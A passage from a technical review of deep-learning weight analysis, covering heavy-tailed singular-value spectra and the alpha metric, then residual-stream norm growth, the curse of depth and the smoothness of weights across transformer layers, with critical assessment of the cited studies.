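Checking the goodness of fit gives partial protection. For the AlexNet layer, the power-law exponent alpha was 2.29 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.05, and Martin and Mahoney found no layer that an exponential or log-normal curve fitted better. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) extended the survey to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 architectures, and 70 to 80 per cent of the exponents fell between 2 and 4. But in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist retested the fits and concluded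 that power laws typically describe the eigenvalues poorly. Hodgkinson and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the theory, accept that log-normal curves and power laws with an exponential cut-off can be impossible to distinguish from power laws in practice.

### How much of the spectrum is random

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), the physicists Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow used random matrices to ask which parts of a trained matrix are distinguishable from noise, rather than to fit the tail. Random matrix theory predicts the spacing between neighbouring singular values as well as their overall range, and it predicts that the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve. The predictions about spacing and vector entries are useful because they can hold even where training has changed the overall shape of the spectrum.

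Most of the singular values and vectors passed both tests. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly departed from randomness, which suggests that these hold most of what the network learned. Thamm and colleagues found that a single exponent could not in general describe the tail of the spectrum. They agree with Martin and Mahoney that training changes the top of the spectrum, but disagree about whether the result is a power law.

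*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) assesses ways of choosing a cutoff below which singular values are treated as noise and removed. A later paper by the same three physicists, *Small singular values matter* (2025), reports that in transformers the smallest singular values also depart from the random prediction, and that removing them hurt language models more than removing ones from the middle of the spectrum. Training may have made the matrix shrink certain directions of its input almost to zero because doing so helps the model.

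### Alpha and the quality of a model

Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that steers training towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay. According to the theory, training does some of this on its own by building up correlations in the weights, and heavy tails are the visible sign, so a smaller alpha should go with better performance on new data. In the theory's usual form, a well-trained layer has an alpha between 2 and 6, a higher value indicates too little training, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting.

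If this is right, anyone could judge a model without test data. Martin and colleagues tested this idea on hundreds of public models. Their best-known measure is a weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages over the layers. Among 19 versions of ResNet, an image classifier, the weighted alpha accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in test error, against 74 per cent for the largest eigenvalue alone. In the VGG series, the largest eigenvalue did better, with 98 per cent against 92, but that series had only six models.

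Martin and colleagues also compared OpenAI's first GPT with the smallest GPT-2, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better data. A lower weighted alpha should indicate a better model, but it was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2. They traced the wrong ranking to GPT's layers, many of which had an unusually small largest eigenvalue. The unweighted exponents ranked the models correctly, since GPT had many more very large ones. This explanation is reasonable, but they already knew which model was better when they decided which measure to trust.

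A contest to predict how well networks generalise gave a cleaner test, because it supplied about 150 image models in groups of equal depth. Within a group, only settings such as batch size and weight decay varied. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that within every group, alpha fell as accuracy rose. But when they pooled the groups for one of the two tasks, alpha rose with accuracy.

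This is Simpson's paradox. For example, two shallow networks might have alphas of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 80 and 82 per cent, while two deep ones have alphas of 4.0 and 3.8 and accuracies of 90 and 92 per cent. At each depth, the network with the lower alpha is more accurate, but across all four networks, higher alphas go with higher accuracy because depth raises both.

The largest eigenvalue had the opposite problem in the same task. It rose with accuracy within groups but fell with accuracy when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups. They argue that weighted alpha works because it combines alpha and the largest eigenvalue, whose errors offset each other, and the paradox disappeared in their data. But the errors may not cancel in another collection of models. A researcher who wants to know whether alpha itself matters should compare models of the same design.

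Later tests on language models have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues computed alpha for every weight matrix in 499 public models and used each model's whole pattern of these exponents as its fingerprint. To predict a model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, they averaged the scores of the three models with the most similar fingerprints. Their predictions were off by about 2 points on average, compared with about 3 for a method that has to run the models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the fingerprint method was less accurate than the method that runs the models.

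This does not show that low exponents make good models, because the method never uses the rule that lower is better. It works if models with similar fingerprints have similar scores, which shared ancestry would explain. Fine-tuning changes the exponents so little that Zhang and colleagues could match 128 fine-tuned models to the right one of eight ancestors 98 per cent of the time. They split the 499 models at random, so most test models probably had close relatives among the reference models. They also describe layers with a large alpha as overtrained, the reverse of Martin and Mahoney's usage.

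*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) found that the best spectral predictor of robustness to unfamiliar data, and even the sign of its correlation with robustness, depended on the architecture and training objective. Among protein models, the correlation was −0.89 for those trained to fill in gaps and +0.82 for those trained to predict the next element. The correlation's average strength was 0.82 when the best measure was chosen separately for each type of model. A single fixed measure, which is the fairer comparison with parameter count, reached 0.72, only slightly better than the 0.69 for parameter count alone.

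Weight statistics other than alpha can also predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on simple statistics of the weights of 120,000 small image networks, and these predictors explained more than 98 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

### Good models with bad exponents

Mason-Williams and colleagues directly challenged the link between alpha and quality. They first argued that rescaling a network's weights can change the weighted alpha without changing the network's outputs. In a two-layer network with the common ReLU non-linearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But it multiplies the first matrix's eigenvalues by 100 and divides the second's by 100. If the exponents are 3 and 4, the weighted alpha (with logarithms to base 10) changes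 by (3 × 2 − 4 × 2)/2 = −1. Plain alpha depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore tested plain alpha in their main experiments. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8 per cent accuracy, and mean alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. Some layers of a trained network are robust, meaning that resetting them to their initial values or to fresh random ones barely affects performance. Resetting the fourth layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but spread the alpha values far outside the range from 2 to 6. Giving the same layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance and spread the alpha values in much the same way.

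GPT-2 behaved similarly. Randomising one of its layers often made almost no difference to its predictions, even though the randomised layer's exponent, alpha, was usually far out of range. The correlation between a randomised layer's alpha and the model's performance was −0.04 for the small GPT-2 and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. The unaltered models also give the theory little support. GPT-2 Large predicts text considerably better than the small GPT-2, but their average alphas were nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.9.

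The randomisation experiments refute the belief that a good model needs good exponents in every layer, or that a layer's alpha shows how much the network depends on it. They do not quite establish Mason-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that such measures have nothing to do with performance or training. A defender could reply that alpha correctly reflected the replacement of a trained layer with noise. Alpha could also still correlate with performance among normally trained models of one design, since their layers are not randomised after training.

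Another of their experiments tested more directly whether learning depends on heavy tails. They fixed the singular values of every layer in advance and let training change only the directions. Networks held at exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all reached about 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, so heavy tails were not necessary for learning this task. But the digits are very easy to classify, and fixing the singular values lowered every network's accuracy by several points, which could have hidden a difference between them.

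They also found that the exponents after training depended on their values before training, and that networks with standard initialisation tend to end up with exponents in the supposedly good range. If so, published models agree partly because their developers used standard initialisation.

### Where the tails could come from

The heavy tails need an explanation whether or not alpha tracks model quality. Independent draws from a distribution with extreme enough values would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, but the entries of trained matrices are not that extreme. The remaining theories therefore have to explain how a heavy-tailed spectrum can arise without extreme weights.

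One theory is that the power law comes from the data. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms, each the product of an error vector and an input vector, so training changes the matrix mostly along directions that are common in its inputs. The variation in large collections of text and images tends to follow a power law, and training could pass this on to the weights. But Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that if data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data should have the same exponents, and they don't. In the models that Martin and colleagues examined, all trained on ImageNet photographs, alpha rose from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers of VGG but stayed near 2 through most of the deepest ResNet.

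Another theory is that the power law comes from noise in training. In the one-weight example used earlier for the edge of stability, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. If each step uses a different random batch of data, the curvature λ varies and so does the multiplier. Suppose the multiplier's size is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and each step also adds a little noise. A typical pair of steps shrinks the weight by a quarter. But one time in 1024, ten steps in a row all increase the weight's size, multiplying it by 58 in total. Over a long run, the chance of finding the weight above some large value x falls only as 1/x, which is a power law.

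Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, analysed this mechanism in general. The mechanism predicts extreme values in the weights themselves, which does not match the observed pattern. They left open whether a version of it could act on the spectrum instead.

Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed a third cause, structure in the matrix. They start from the fact that the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix tend not to be close together, which is called repulsion. In a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the gap between the two eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is small only if a is close to c and b is close to zero. If the matrix has to be diagonal, b is always zero and the gap is |a − c|, so eigenvalues are close together more often because only the first condition has to be met by chance. Other kinds of structure, such as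 independent blocks, weaken repulsion to an intermediate degree.

In one family of random matrices, a number κ sets the strength of the repulsion between eigenvalues. As κ grows without limit, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. As κ shrinks, the tail gets heavier, even if none of the matrix entries are extreme. With an added term for the spikes, the family reproduced all five stages in a small version of AlexNet trained with different batch sizes.

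Of the three theories, this one fits the evidence best, because it produces heavy-tailed spectra from matrices with ordinary entries and allows for differences between architectures. It also fits the non-random singular vectors that Thamm and colleagues found. But Hodgkinson and colleagues chose κ to match each spectrum, and a family with an adjustable shape should fit a range of spectra. A stronger test would calculate κ from the architecture and training recipe before looking at the weights.

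### Why alpha might predict quality

In *SETOL*, Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs (2025) try to explain why a heavier tail should go with a better model. They treat each layer as a student learning to match a teacher, a standard set-up in the statistical physics of learning. They derive a formula for a layer's quality from the tail of its spectrum, in which the ideal alpha is about 2. They call the theory semi-empirical because it takes the measured spectrum as an input and does not derive the tail. They tested its assumptions on a three-layer network.

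*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, October 2026) offers a derivation from Bayesian statistics. Bayesians compare models by the marginal likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over its possible weights. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. Calculating it normally requires the training data, but Wilson and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the final layer's weights are enough to compare models trained on the same data.

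The assumptions are strong. The network performs regression with a squared error. It fits its training data exactly, and its final weights are the smallest ones that do so. Language models meet none of these literally, because they choose between tokens and never fit their training text exactly. Given the assumptions, the free energy of a final matrix W with m outputs is

(λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ),

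where λ now stands for the strength of a preference for small weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and the determinant is their product. If λ takes the value that minimises the expression, it reduces to a constant plus half the logarithm of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean divided by their geometric mean. For the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, the means are 3.3 and 2.5, and the second part comes to 0.14.

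This formula fits poorly with the paper's title. The two means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the free energy is lowest when the spectrum is perfectly flat. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this ideal case, then consider spectra from the family of Hodgkinson and colleagues. They prove that the free energy of these spectra has a minimum at a particular heaviness, and that this minimum falls as κ rises. But the optimum fixes the average eigenvalue, and with a fixed average, a larger κ brings the spectrum closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which means a lighter tail in the sense used by Hodgkinson and colleagues. The derivation may justify using the spectrum to judge a model, but it gives little support for the rule that a smaller alpha is better.

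The measurements are encouraging but limited. Among image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models (2 to 397 billion parameters) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.66 about one time in six, and 0.77 about one time in ten. Larger models in a family are also usually better, so model size would be a hard baseline to beat. The measure failed for vision transformers and for networks trained with dropout (random deletion of activations) before the last layer, and the older measures based on alpha did no better there.

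Wilson and colleagues report much higher correlations, from 0.93 to 0.99, between the free energy and the test loss over the course of single training runs. For the image models, these correlations depend on setting λ in hindsight, from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. If training mainly changes the overall size of the weights, the free energy for a fixed λ is lowest when the average eigenvalue equals 1/λ. Their choice of λ puts that minimum at exactly the epoch with the lowest test error, so the agreement between the two minima follows partly from how λ was chosen. When they recomputed λ at every epoch, the correlation was poor, and they list the need to tune λ afterwards as a limitation.

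### Pruning, learning rates and HTMuon

Engineers already use alpha, although the theory behind it is unsettled. Lu and colleagues (2024) used it to decide how many weights to prune, or delete, from each layer of a language model, removing more from layers that looked undertrained. Zhou and colleagues (2023) used it to set a separate learning rate for each layer, so that undertrained layers take larger steps. Mason-Williams and colleagues list further uses, including choosing weight decay, deciding when to stop training and describing the stages of grokking.

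A rule can help in practice even if the theory behind it is wrong, provided it does better than alternatives that need as little computation. The criticism matters most for pruning, which depends on knowing which layers a network can spare. In the digit networks, the first layer mattered most, and resetting it lowered accuracy by about 40 points. It also had the highest average alpha, 4.8, so a rule that prunes high-alpha layers most would have removed the most from it. The first layer's matrix has a different shape from the others, which affects the estimate of alpha, but a pruning rule would have to work despite that.

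The most direct attempt to exploit heavy tails is HTMuon, an optimiser that modifies Muon, which Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to one before taking a step. In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this limits heavy tails in the weights and gives too much influence to noisy directions. HTMuon instead raises each singular value to the power 0.125. Singular values of 10,000 and 1, which Muon would make equal, become about 3.2 and 1, so the stronger direction still has more influence on the step.

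Pang and colleagues trained small models with the LLaMA architecture on web text and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay. HTMuon did best at every size. Its lead over Muon was nearly a point in the two smallest models, almost nothing at 350 million parameters and 0.16 at 1 billion, where Pang and colleagues applied the HTMuon step only once every five steps to save time. They did not test larger models.

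The weights trained with HTMuon had lower exponents in most layers, as the theory predicts for a better model. But HTMuon also preserves information about which directions have the strongest gradients, which could improve training regardless of the tails. Pang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by replacing the singular values with a fixed heavy-tailed list. This beat Muon but not HTMuon, so the sizes of the original singular values evidently matter too. Even the fixed list gives more weight to the strongest directions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tails. Muon's success is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Muon makes every singular value equal, which should be about the worst thing an optimiser could do for heavy tails, yet it beat AdamW at all four sizes.

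## Mapping how far a pattern extends: gradual change across layers

A spectrum describes a single matrix, but other regularities concern how a network changes from one layer to the next. Someone who finds such a pattern in one model needs to check whether it holds at every depth and for every token, in other model families and sizes, and throughout training. Most of these checks take little computation because they only require running trained models on some text. The cases where the pattern breaks deserve the most attention, since several explanations usually fit the main trend and fewer fit those cases.

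### Growth in the residual stream

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers. The norm of its residual stream at a given token is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. Across dozens of prompts that resemble GPT-2's training text, this norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers, it grows roughly 4.9-fold (1.045³⁶).

We should expect the residual stream to grow somewhat in length, because every layer adds a vector to it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) work out the simplest case in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. The stream starts with length 1, and each layer adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the length after l layers is √(1 + l). If the added vectors all point the same way as the stream,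 the length is 1 + l instead.

Between layers 5 and 41, perpendicular vectors would give 2.6-fold growth and aligned ones 7-fold. GPT-2 XL's growth is 4.9-fold, between the two, so only the shape of the curve shows that something unusual is happening. With perpendicular vectors, growth would slow from 8 per cent per layer to about 1 per cent, and with aligned ones from 17 per cent to about 2. In GPT-2 XL it stays near 4.5 per cent, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Later layers must therefore add longer vectors than earlier ones. Measurements of the blocks' outputs confirm this, although attention outputs seem to stop growing at the 4.5 per cent rate at around layer 30.

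This differs from the standard theoretical baseline, in which the variance of the stream rises in proportion to the number of layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives this rise from the constant variance of each block's output, and notes that blocks near the end can therefore change the stream much less than early ones.

### Tokens and models that break the pattern

The clearest exception is the first token, a marker that the software puts before the text. Its norm rises sharply in the first few layers and then follows a different curve from the rest. Massive activations often appear at this token too. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, also behave differently. These positions receive no information from other tokens, so their vectors are nearly the same whatever the text is.

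Averaging over all tokens can hide such an exception or create a new one. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared sixteen models on a geometric measure of effective depth. Fifteen fell below a reference value, and Gemma-3-12b was above it. At layer 7, the vector at Gemma's first token position had eleven times the ordinary norm. Rescaling every token's vector to the same norm brought Gemma below the reference value too. The ratio of effective depth to number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the trained networks and versions with random weights, so much of that pattern evidently comes from the architecture.

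The growth curve also varies between models. In the smallest GPT-2 and a compressed version of it, the norm grows faster than exponentially. In most other open models, it grows exponentially at a steady rate over long stretches of layers, but in some models from EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia, it falls across some layers.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports total growth of 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B. The average rates per layer are 11, 8 and 33 per cent respectively, so GPT-2 is close to Qwen in total growth but closer to Gemma in rate. Growth of 4.4-fold at 33 per cent per layer takes only about five layers, so the totals must cover ranges of different lengths. A map across models should report both the rate and the range of layers it applies to.

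### Larger weights or hidden information

LayerNorm normalises every block's input to the same size, so the growth of the stream can't by itself explain why later blocks write longer vectors. Later layers may have larger weights, including LayerNorm's learned scales. Alternatively, some property of the stream may survive normalisation and make the outputs longer. For example, one input might contain a single feature while another of equal length contains five. A block that responds separately to each feature would write a longer vector for the second input. If features accumulate with depth, the outputs could grow even if the weights were no larger in later layers.

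We can separate the theories by feeding every layer the same kind of random input, so that any growth in the outputs must come from the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward blocks' responses to random vectors grow at the right rate, but only from layer 30 to layer 43. The comparable test for attention uses the product of the two matrices through which each head reads a token and writes the result to the stream. The Frobenius norm of this product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gives the typical output length for a random input. Taken across the 25 heads in each layer, this norm grows from layer to layer at about the same rate as attention's real output.

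Both results favour the larger-weights explanation but leave much unexplained. The random inputs are a poor stand-in for real ones because they give outputs of the wrong size, about five times too long for attention, and switch on roughly four times as many feed-forward neurons. No single feed-forward matrix grows at the required rate. The share of neurons that an input switches on does rise exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20, for both random and real inputs. This rise must come from how the weights and biases are arranged, which a plot of weight norms cannot show.

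In the smaller GPT-2 models, the writing matrices grow with depth while the reading matrices do not, which fits the larger-weights theory. But Conjecture found much weaker growth in the writing matrices of GPT-2 Large and XL, even though XL is the model with the long stretch of steady exponential growth.

LayerNorm's scales may account for part of the difference. The attention measurements in GPT-2 XL used TransformerLens's processed weights, which include the scales. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) mapped these scales in sixteen models from nine families. In most of them, the scales at the feed-forward blocks change with depth, and in LLaMA-2 7B they grow almost without interruption. The scales at the attention blocks show no clear trend. The feed-forward scales in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B also show no clear trend, so if the stream grows in those three models too, something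 else must cause the growth.

Srivastava and Kanan also found that the vector of scales gradually changes direction as it grows. Projected onto a plane, the vectors for successive layers of LLaMA-2 7B form an arc of about 143 degrees. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this arc as a code for a layer's position in the network. It is weaker evidence for such a code than it looks, because any sequence of vectors in which neighbours are more alike than distant ones tends to form a smooth curve in such a projection, whether or not the network uses the direction for anything.

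Tracking the weights during training gives a clue to why the growth might end up in the scales. In Pythia, Conjecture found that LayerNorm's scales shrink in the first block during training and grow in later ones, roughly in order of depth. The feed-forward matrices grow rapidly, peak between 20,000 and 40,000 steps and then shrink, though in the largest model they level off more than they shrink. Conjecture suspects weight decay, which developers usually apply to matrices but not to LayerNorm's scales. Training could then reduce the penalty without changing the outputs by shrinking the matrices and enlarging the scales. Training a model without weight decay would test this.

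### Why training might favour growth

Even a complete account of which weights produce the growth would not explain why training arrives at such weights. One suggestion is that a layer can reduce a feature's relative size more easily than it can delete the feature. To delete it, the layer has to write the feature's exact negative, but the layer reads only the normalised stream, which does not contain the feature's true size. If later layers write at a larger scale, older contributions become smaller relative to the stream. When the stream grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, the relative length of a vector already in it halves about every 16 layers.

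The first token and the padding tokens give this idea some support. Their vectors are nearly the same in every text, so a layer can cancel them by writing a fixed vector, and these are the positions where the norm doesn't follow the usual curve. The EleutherAI models are evidence against the idea, at least in its strong form, because their norm falls, which means later layers cancel some of what earlier ones wrote. Perhaps those layers can predict the normalisation factor well enough to do so.

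*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes a similar argument with numbers. After L independent contributions of length 1, the stream has length √L, so the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it. Weight decay limits how large the weights can grow, so the larger output probably comes from the normalisation scales.

This explanation is incomplete for GPT-2 XL. If a layer wrote a vector as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the stream would grow by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent. Growth of 4.5 per cent requires a perpendicular vector only 30 per cent as long as the stream, or a perfectly aligned one only 4.5 per cent as long. The measured outputs are between 4.5 and 30 per cent as long as the stream, so each layer partly reinforces what is already there, and none comes close to overwriting it.

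### The curse of depth

GPT-2 and most later language models use pre-norm, which normalises what each block reads from the residual stream but not the stream itself. The original transformer and BERT used post-norm, which normalises the stream after each addition. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that pre-norm lets the stream grow until the deep layers contribute little.

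Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and retested each model on MMLU. Removing a layer beyond about the eighteenth often made almost no difference. In BERT-Large, by contrast, it was the early layers that could be removed with little effect. Because BERT differs from the other models in many ways besides normalisation, they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, and found the same contrast.

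Their explanation uses the derivative of a block. A pre-norm block computes x + f(norm(x)). If the stream has standard deviation σ, a small change in x changes norm(x) by an amount proportional to 1/σ. The derivative of the whole block is therefore the identity plus a term that shrinks as σ grows. When σ is large enough, the block passes its input on almost unchanged.

According to the abstract, the variance grows exponentially with depth, but the supporting lemma only shows that growth is at least linear and at most exponential. The argument also treats the strength of f as constant across layers, but in GPT-2 XL the outputs grow along with the stream, so each layer can keep roughly the same share of it. Fast growth alone does not make later layers weak. They become weak if their outputs grow more slowly than the stream, or if they mostly lengthen the stream without changing its direction,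 since the next block uses only the direction. The second possibility may well apply to LLaMA2-13B, where Sun and colleagues found that the stream's direction hardly changes over the last third of the layers.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of the same width but different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively, but they also had more parameters.

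As a remedy, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. In the 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance at the last layer to about 25 instead of 175 and reduced perplexity from 26.7 to 25.8. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.7. The effect depends on where the scaling is applied. In an image model, the same scaling after LayerNorm reduced accuracy from 67.9 to 66.4 per cent, while scaling the outputs of the blocks raised it to 68.8 per cent.

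Lower perplexity does not show that the deep layers contribute more. Sun and colleagues found that removing deep layers from their small model hurt performance more when the model used LayerNorm Scaling. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the method on larger models and found that it did not discernibly improve how they used their depth. It seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers, so it may help for a different reason from the one that motivated it.

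### Shrinking the stream or enlarging it

Newer designs give a better test of whether growth itself is the problem. Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's norm separately from its direction. Their model removes the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest to a controlled fraction of the stream's norm, so a layer mainly turns the stream. In an 18-layer model, this made the norm about 120 times smaller than in an ordinary model. Training loss was lower at every depth from 18 to 40 layers, and the deepest models improved most. The total angle the stream turned also grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas in ordinary models it began to level off.

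LayerRoPE, Srivastava and Kanan's design, does the opposite. All layers share one vector of scales at each input and output site, and a few learned numbers determine how that vector grows and rotates with depth. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, its stream ended with 4 times the variance of ordinary pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Yet LayerRoPE performed best. At 6.7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.545 for pre-norm, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.377 for LayerRoPE. In a series of very narrow networks, pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, while LayerRoPE kept improving almost steadily up to 512.

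Two methods that shrink the stream improve on pre-norm, and so does one that enlarges it, so the stream's size probably isn't what limits deep layers. This makes sense, because doubling the initial vector and every block's output would leave all the normalised inputs, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. A layer's effect depends on the size of its output relative to the stream and on the output's direction. None of these comparisons tests this in isolation, because each design changes several things at once. For example, Figliolia and Millidge's layers also have learned gates, and LayerRoPE adds scales to the blocks' outputs.

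### Do the weights change smoothly?

A steady trend in norms raises the question of whether the weights themselves change smoothly with depth. This matters for theory because a residual layer, which maps x to x + f(x, W), has the form of one step in a standard numerical method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, W(t)), with depth as time. The analogy is good if each step is small and neighbouring layers have similar weights. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) reports that Marion and colleagues showed training can steer deep residual networks towards such equations. Measurements are needed to determine whether the weights of real language models are smooth in this sense.

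*DOCS* (2025) found that neighbouring layers in open language models have similar weights and that the similarity falls with distance. Jeong and colleagues looked at something more specific, the direction with the largest singular value in each matrix. For matrices that read from the stream, they compared the input directions of neighbouring layers, and for those that write to it, the output directions. They used the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and averages about 0.012 for random ones of this size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages over all neighbouring pairs were:

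| Matrix | Contact with the stream | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | reads | 0.82 |
| Attention key | reads | 0.77 |
| Attention value | reads | 0.13 |
| Attention output | writes | 0.89 |
| Feed-forward gate | reads | 0.80 |
| Feed-forward up | reads | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward down | writes | 0.70 |

The value matrix, which determines what attention copies from a token, is a clear exception, and this suggests a cause. In small networks that Jeong and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, the similarity was 0.96 with residual connections and the ReLU non-linearity, 0.36 without the residual connections, and 0.26 without ReLU.

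Residual connections send almost the same error signal to neighbouring layers, so their gradients are similar from the first step. But without a non-linearity, layers can drift apart, because rotating their internal coordinates relative to one another does not change what the network computes. In one such run, the similarity fell from 0.99 after the first pass through the data to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. When Jeong and colleagues removed the part of each update that caused the drift, the similarity stayed above 0.8 over the same period. ReLU prevents most of the drift because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates changes the output.

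In a transformer, no non-linearity acts directly on the value matrix's output. Jeong and colleagues added one there in small transformers and retrained them. The similarity of the value matrices' output directions rose from 0.04 to 0.47, and perplexity barely changed. This is strong evidence for their account of the exception, at least for models with 34 million parameters.

However, the smoothness is limited. In the digit network with a similarity of 0.96, the average over all directions, weighted by their squared singular values, was only 0.25. The strongest direction therefore changes gradually while much of the rest of the matrix does not, which gives little support to the differential-equation picture for the weights as a whole. The pattern also held in only four of five further models, failing in Gemma-3-12B, whose writing matrices had little shared structure. Gemma-3-12B was also an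 outlier in the effective-depth comparison, because of its first token. The two exceptions may be unrelated, but it would be sensible to check next whether they have a common cause.

The layers' computations may be more alike than their weights. Jeong and colleagues cite work by Li and Papyan, who found that the strongest directions in the derivatives of residual blocks align across depth, and that this alignment vanishes without residual connections. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) examined which prompts have the most similar activations in 24 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt's closest neighbours changed with depth, but they were largely the same at similar depths in different models.

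### Predictable weights that break the model

A trend in the weights can be statistically strong and still miss what the model depends on to work. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tried to predict the weights of each layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small 30-layer model, from those of the layers before it. Wietrzykowski predicted each weight with a simple function of the layer number l, built from l, l², a sine and a cosine, and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for. R² is zero when a prediction is no better than using the average, and negative when it is worse.

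R² for the predicted weights averaged 0.91 for the feed-forward gate matrices and 0.82 for the query matrices, but only 0.08 for the attention output matrices and −0.66 for the value matrices. When Wietrzykowski replaced one layer's weights with predicted ones, perplexity rose from 22.6 to 26.2. With nine or more predicted layers, the model was useless, with perplexity above 100,000.

Even the best R², 0.91, leaves 9 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.09, or 30 per cent of the typical variation in the weights. A change of that size can do a lot of damage. In another experiment, Wietrzykowski multiplied the weights of nine apparently redundant layers by 0.7, which changes every weight by 30 per cent, and perplexity rose to 928, compared with only 27 when the multiplier was 0.9.

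Wietrzykowski also replaced each layer in turn with the average of its two neighbours. Perplexity rose more than 600-fold for layer 11 and by 6 per cent for layer 12, and it fell slightly for layer 17. Importance therefore changes abruptly between adjacent layers, and the smooth prediction gives no reason to single out layer 11. These numbers come from ten test sentences, which are too few to make much of the small differences but probably enough to trust the large ones.

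The 0.0 per cent changes for the first and last layers in this map are probably artefacts. They make these layers appear perfectly redundant, but an end layer has only one neighbour, so the replacement probably never happened. When Wietrzykowski added noise to the last layer instead, perplexity rose to 1,289.

A third result is that, in all seven kinds of matrix, the change in weights from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.50 with the following change. Independent layers would produce the same correlation. If three layers have unrelated weights a, b and c with equal variance, the changes b − a and c − b contain b with opposite signs, and their correlation is exactly −1/2. This is a simpler explanation than Wietrzykowski's, which is that the weights oscillate, with each layer partly undoing the previous one.

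If the weights changed smoothly, successive changes would tend to have the same sign. The −0.50 is therefore evidence against smooth change in individual weights, and it is hard to reconcile with an R² of 0.91. Both could be true if the layers shared a large component that barely changes with depth, but then the prediction would succeed mainly by repeating that component, and the layer number would add little accuracy.

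### From a map to a cause: weight banding

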